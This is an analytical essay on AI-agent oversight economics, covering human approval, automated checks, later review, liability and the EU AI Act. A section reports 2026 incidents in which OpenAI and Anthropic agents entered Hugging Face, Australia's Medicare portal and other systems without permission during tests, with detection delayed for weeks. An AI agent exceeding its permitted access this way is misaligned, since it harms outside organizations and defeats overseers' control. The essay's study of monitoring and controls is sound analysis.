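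On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for individual and Team customers in most of its Claude apps. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward. Earlier versions did this only on the individual and Team plans. Settings can change this default, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

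### Agents outside coding

Much of this evidence is about programmers, who can undo most of an agent's edits and often understand its commands. Agents in other jobs seem to have less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that 68% of the agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in, and 47% took fewer than five. The study surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in detail, across 26 fields, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).

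In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out beforehand. One agent looked up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviewed whether treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. It could decide how to do each task but couldn't add a fourth. A fixed sequence works much like a restricted environment, except that it limits the agent's tasks rather than its files and network access.

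These figures are from 2025, and agents have improved quickly since then. The figures also don't show what people did when they stepped in. Someone who answers an agent's question after eight steps may not have checked those steps.

Even the enthusiastic customers in Vorwerck's article require human approval before some actions. An engineer at Gusto approves each command by hand when the agent works on live systems. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but he reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, which, unlike many code edits, can't be undone once someone has read them.

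*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that deployers combine approval at set points, live monitoring and review in batches, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Deployers can require fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

A developer who approves an agent's command is usually entitled to decide what happens to her project, but a customer who asks a customer service agent for a refund isn't entitled to approve it. Showing him a permission prompt would therefore be useless. An automated check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would also fail, because he did ask for the refund. As Michael and Roesner point out, a customer service agent has to help many people with conflicting aims without letting any of them set its permissions. The company has to set the limits, for instance by letting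 the agent refund up to $50 and sending larger claims to an employee.

There is even less evidence on payments. Yan's participants could refuse two purchases they hadn't requested, the lounge pass and a $12 travel insurance policy. Those asked to approve every action still let through about a third of each, while those shown only what the AI model passed on to them let through 39% of the lounge passes and half of the insurance policies. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and a clerk who checks an agent's invoices for a living might be more careful, or might click through them as quickly as Anthropic's testers did.

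## Will cost push deployers of AI agents toward controls that act only after harm?

Cost will probably lead deployers to stop having people approve each of an agent's actions. It is less likely to make them rely on later review alone, because software can now block many bad actions for little more than it costs to look for them afterward. Deployers have the most reason to act only after harm, or not at all, when software is bad at judging an action and someone else bears the loss.

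The case for expecting deployers to rely on later review rests on four claims:

1. People can't approve an agent's actions at a reasonable cost, because it takes so many.
2. Automated checks also cost too much, or they miss too many bad actions.
3. Later review finds bad actions early enough to recover much of the loss.
4. Deployers bear little of the loss that remains.

A deployer that can recover most of its losses may accept later review, even if it has to bear the rest. If it can recover little but others bear most of the loss, it has no reason to pay even for later review, and its cheapest choice is to have no controls.

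### Can people keep up with an agent?

Suppose the chair company's agent takes 500 actions a day. If a manager checked each one as carefully as she did invoices, at $6 of her time, her approvals would cost $3,000 a day, which is too expensive. Most people approve an agent's requests much faster. Participants in Yan's experiment who approved every action took about eight seconds per action, so 500 approvals would take a little over an hour. The company could afford that hour but would get little protection from it, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

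A software company ran into this problem when AI multiplied the work its engineers had to approve. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can examine before the changes join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

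By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Some of that increase had company-wide causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to read, and the company changed how it checked them.

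| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company cut back on human approval, as the argument predicts. But software examined most changes before they joined the main code, so the company didn't rely only on finding faults later. At most 16% of changes had neither a human nor an automated review. The automated reviews may still be weaker than the human ones they replaced. He and colleagues counted reviews, and a review that only leaves comments doesn't block a change, because the author can ignore them.

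The price of writing code helps explain the shift. The company's spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a careful 15-minute review costs $25. Human approval can become one of the largest expenses when AI makes the work cheap.

He and colleagues found no sign that faults multiplied. The share of pull requests that engineers accepted fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature.

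The researchers acknowledge that these measures can miss many faults. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were reading the code closely. Some faults also take longer than two weeks to cause trouble. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many fairly new programs, so other companies may not do as well.

Evidence from other organizations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. For changes that did show signs, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. But reviewers left about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024,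 which suggests they were reading less closely.

Review was much rarer for people the study calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once. The share of their changes that was reviewed fell below 30% overall, and to 40% in projects that were active throughout. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so agents probably explain only part of the difference.

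*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made to open-source projects with AI closed without any explicit review, even though these projects often accept changes from strangers. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for changes people wrote without AI.

### Are automated checks too expensive or too weak?

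Suppose an agent pays the chair company's invoices and an automated check examines each payment first. The check costs 60 cents per invoice, catches 83% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 0.4% of the good ones. Anthropic measured those two rates for its check on coding agents in March 2026. The 60 cents is an assumption, and the other figures come from the earlier fictional example, in which one invoice in 200 is bad. The same formulas give these costs per invoice.

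| Loss from a bad invoice | No control | Detection only | Automated blocking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.88 | $1.37 |
| $400 | $2.00 | $1.77 | $1.14 | $1.51 |
| $2,000 | $10.00 | $6.41 | $2.50 | $2.30 |
| $10,000 | $50.00 | $29.61 | $9.30 | $6.25 |

Using no controls is cheapest for losses below about $193, blocking alone is cheapest from there to about $1,450, and combining blocking with detection is cheapest above that. Detection alone is never cheapest here, whereas it was cheapest for losses from $288 to $2,640 when a manager did the blocking.

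The check costs about 80 cents per invoice, including the cost of false blocks, and prevents 83% of the losses. Later review costs about 60 cents, including corrections, but recovers only 42%. The extra 20 cents is worth paying except when losses are smallest, and then the company does best to use neither.

This result depends on the check's assumed price and on its accuracy. If the check cost more than about $1 per invoice, detection alone would again be cheapest for some losses just above $288. If the check had the error rates of Anthropic's quick filter, which stopped far more good actions, detection alone would be cheapest for losses from $288 to about $1,640.

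The 70% catch rate for later review may be too high for errors that get past the software. If the accountant found only 35% of those errors, adding her review would be worth its cost only for losses above about $2,850, instead of $1,450.

When Anthropic announced that its automated check would become the default, it stopped charging users on individual and Team plans for the additional computing the check requires. It also reports that users of the check on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. The check may not have caused all of that increase, because people who already leave agents running for hours may be more likely to choose it. Even so, a deployer concerned only with cost has little reason to turn the check off.

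The error rates all come from coding, and a payment check would have to judge different things. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. With invoices, a matching purchase order is fairly clear evidence of permission. But a check that compares only the order and the invoice can't tell whether the goods arrived, so it might catch far fewer than 83% of the bad payments.

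Advance approval is harder to justify when the human reviewer is tired. Suppose the manager still spends $6 on each invoice and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers. Adding her approval to later review is then worth the cost only for losses above about $17,700, compared with $2,640 when she caught 90%. But a person who clicks through requests probably spends less than $6 of time on each. At 50 cents, the threshold would be about $3,750, so a weak human check can still be worth having if it's quick.

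Once the company has both the automated check and later review, even the careful manager's approval is worth adding only for losses above about $15,700, because the software has already stopped most of the bad invoices she would have caught. Cost therefore leads the company to reserve human approval for its largest payments and have software check the rest.

### Does later detection come in time?

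In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

| Whose systems | When agents entered | When the developer identified it | When the developer gave notice |
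|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Three organizations in Anthropic's tests | From April | By July 24 | July 27 |

OpenAI identified its agents' role at Hugging Face a week after the intrusion ended, but it had seen warning signs earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had accessed the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI dealt with an outage the agents had caused and then resumed testing. The people in charge of that response didn't know what the internal team had seen in May.

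In this case, detection came early enough to stop the agents, but nobody acted on it. By the time OpenAI made the connection, its agents had run programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Knight Capital's staff similarly failed to act on the 97 e-mails that arrived before the market opened.

The Medicare case took much longer. Medicare in Australia is the country's public health insurance, unrelated to the American program of the same name. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the statistics portal on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing what it called billions of test and training runs. It emailed the agency that runs the portal 29 days after that.

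OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and staff at the agency didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

The harm appears to have been limited, since the portal contained overall statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. But if an agent made the clerk's $900 payment every hour for 54 days before anyone noticed, the company would lose almost $1.2 million. An organization also can't take back copied files, although it can replace stolen passwords before somebody uses them again.

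Anthropic's case shows that detection after the fact can be fast once somebody looks. The company began reviewing records on July 23 and had found all three intrusions by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test sessions. At three minutes per session, one person would need about three and a half years of full-time work to read them all.

The earliest intrusion dated from April, but Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Most of the delay occurred because nobody examined the records. Software could reduce such delays at modest cost by checking each session as it ends.

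These incidents happened in developers' own tests and training runs, often with fewer safeguards than in public products, so they don't show how long customers take to find mistakes. A company might notice a missing payment sooner than a developer notices one strange session among billions, or it might take longer because it keeps fewer records and has less expertise. As in the fraud survey, cases that nobody found are not included.

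Later review may also deter fewer bad actions than it did among American hospitals, because punishment does not deter software the way it deters staff.

### Who pays for what remains?

A deployer bears much of the loss when its agent damages the deployer's own property. If the agent deletes the chair company's invoices, the company has to restore them. But if the agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger, the customer suffers, and the company pays only if the customer or a regulator makes it pay.

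Courts can hold deployers responsible under existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about C$650, but an airline that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to check what the chatbot tells people.

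Intrusions into other organizations' systems are a harder case. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorized access to computers. These laws usually require proof that a person intended the access, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to break in. Investigators have begun to look at these cases anyway. Axios reported in August that the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face.

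A victim can't claim compensation for harm it doesn't know about. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's tests learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them. A loss can also exceed what the deployer owns, which is the problem Shavell described with penalties imposed after harm.

A company that bears only part of the loss won't necessarily turn to later review. Suppose the automated check is available and outsiders bear 80% of the loss from each bad invoice. The company will then use no control for losses up to about $960, though blocking would be better for everyone together above $193. It will add later review to the check only above about $7,250, instead of the $1,450 that would apply if it bore the full loss. Detection alone is still never the cheapest choice, because bearing less of the loss makes every control less worthwhile to the company.

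Insurance can have the same effect. Suppose the company's policy pays everything above a $100 deductible for each bad invoice, and the premium doesn't depend on how the company checks payments. Even if each bad invoice costs $2,000, the check then saves the company about 42 cents per invoice and costs about 80 cents. The company will pay for the check only if the deductible is above about $193. An insurer can correct this by requiring the check or charging less to companies that use it. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the company bears the full $2,000 again and has good reason to block bad invoices.

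The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties before any harm occurs. These duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system operates. Developers must design the system so that these people can understand its limits and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a sensible precaution because people often click through permission prompts.

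These duties haven't taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once they apply, a regulator can fine a deployer for breaking them even if nobody has been hurt. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

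For most high-risk uses, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. One exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the other high-risk uses, a deployer could probably comply by having trained staff watch the system and stop it when something goes wrong. An agent that writes software or buys office chairs usually falls outside the high-risk categories.

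### Companies that added blocks after incidents

After its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and moved to restrict internet access and isolate its test environments more strictly. It also put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning to intervene sooner. Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found evidence that its agents had reached the internet.

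A pause blocks useful work along with dangerous work. The companies accepted that loss after incidents that embarrassed them publicly, even though most of the direct harm had fallen on others. Both pauses came after the intrusions, so they are better evidence that companies can respond to harm than that they will prevent it.

Amazon may have taken a similar step for code that engineers write with AI. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement. The company said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In a separate statement, Amazon said that the one incident involving AI occurred after an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool.

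More limited measures have better support. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, cites a *Business Insider* report on an internal Amazon document that announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of its retail business. The temporary rules covered about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. Such rules are much like an approval limit for large invoices.

Amazon itself has confirmed adding another block. After an interruption at its cloud computing business, it began requiring a colleague's review before an engineer could get access to live systems. Press reports had linked the interruption to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause problems with any tool. The new review is therefore a clear return to prevention, but weak evidence about AI in particular.

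### Can ordinary incentives solve the problem?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organizations can control AI with methods much like those they use for other technologies. They say companies can audit systems, monitor them, limit their access and build in automatic stops, so the choice is not just between a person approving every decision and no control at all. They expect that as AI takes over more tasks, more of people's work will consist of controlling it.

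They also think companies have commercial reasons to do this. An AI system that often does the wrong thing isn't much use to a business, so companies will be slow to adopt one for important work until they can control it. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with serious accidents lost ground to more cautious ones. Where a company's interests don't protect the public, they favor industry-specific rules.

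The software company that He and colleagues describe fits this account fairly well. It moved most of its checking to software when people couldn't keep up, and the available measures of quality didn't get worse. Amazon's restrictions on critical systems also fit. The invoice example shows why such changes can happen without a new law: a cheap automated check saves the company money even if nobody requires it.

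But companies adapt only to harm that they can see and that hurts them too. After a car crash, everyone knows who was hit and whose car it was. If an agent quietly copies files from a stranger's server, the stranger may never find out. Even OpenAI, which had detailed records and expert staff, received warnings for weeks without recognizing what they meant. An ordinary deployer with a small security team could easily take longer.

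The harm may also be too small for any one deployer to investigate. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent with the same fault, and it costs each of them $300 a year in duplicate payments. No company has much reason to spend $2,000 finding the cause, though together they lose $3 million a year. The agent's developer could find the fault once and correct it for all of them. But if the companies bear the losses and don't know about them, the developer has little commercial reason to look.

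Developers' default settings may therefore matter more than deployers' calculations. Most companies won't estimate how often their agents make mistakes, just as the chair company probably never calculated its approval limit. They will use whatever checks come with the product, unless those checks interrupt people so often that employees turn them off.
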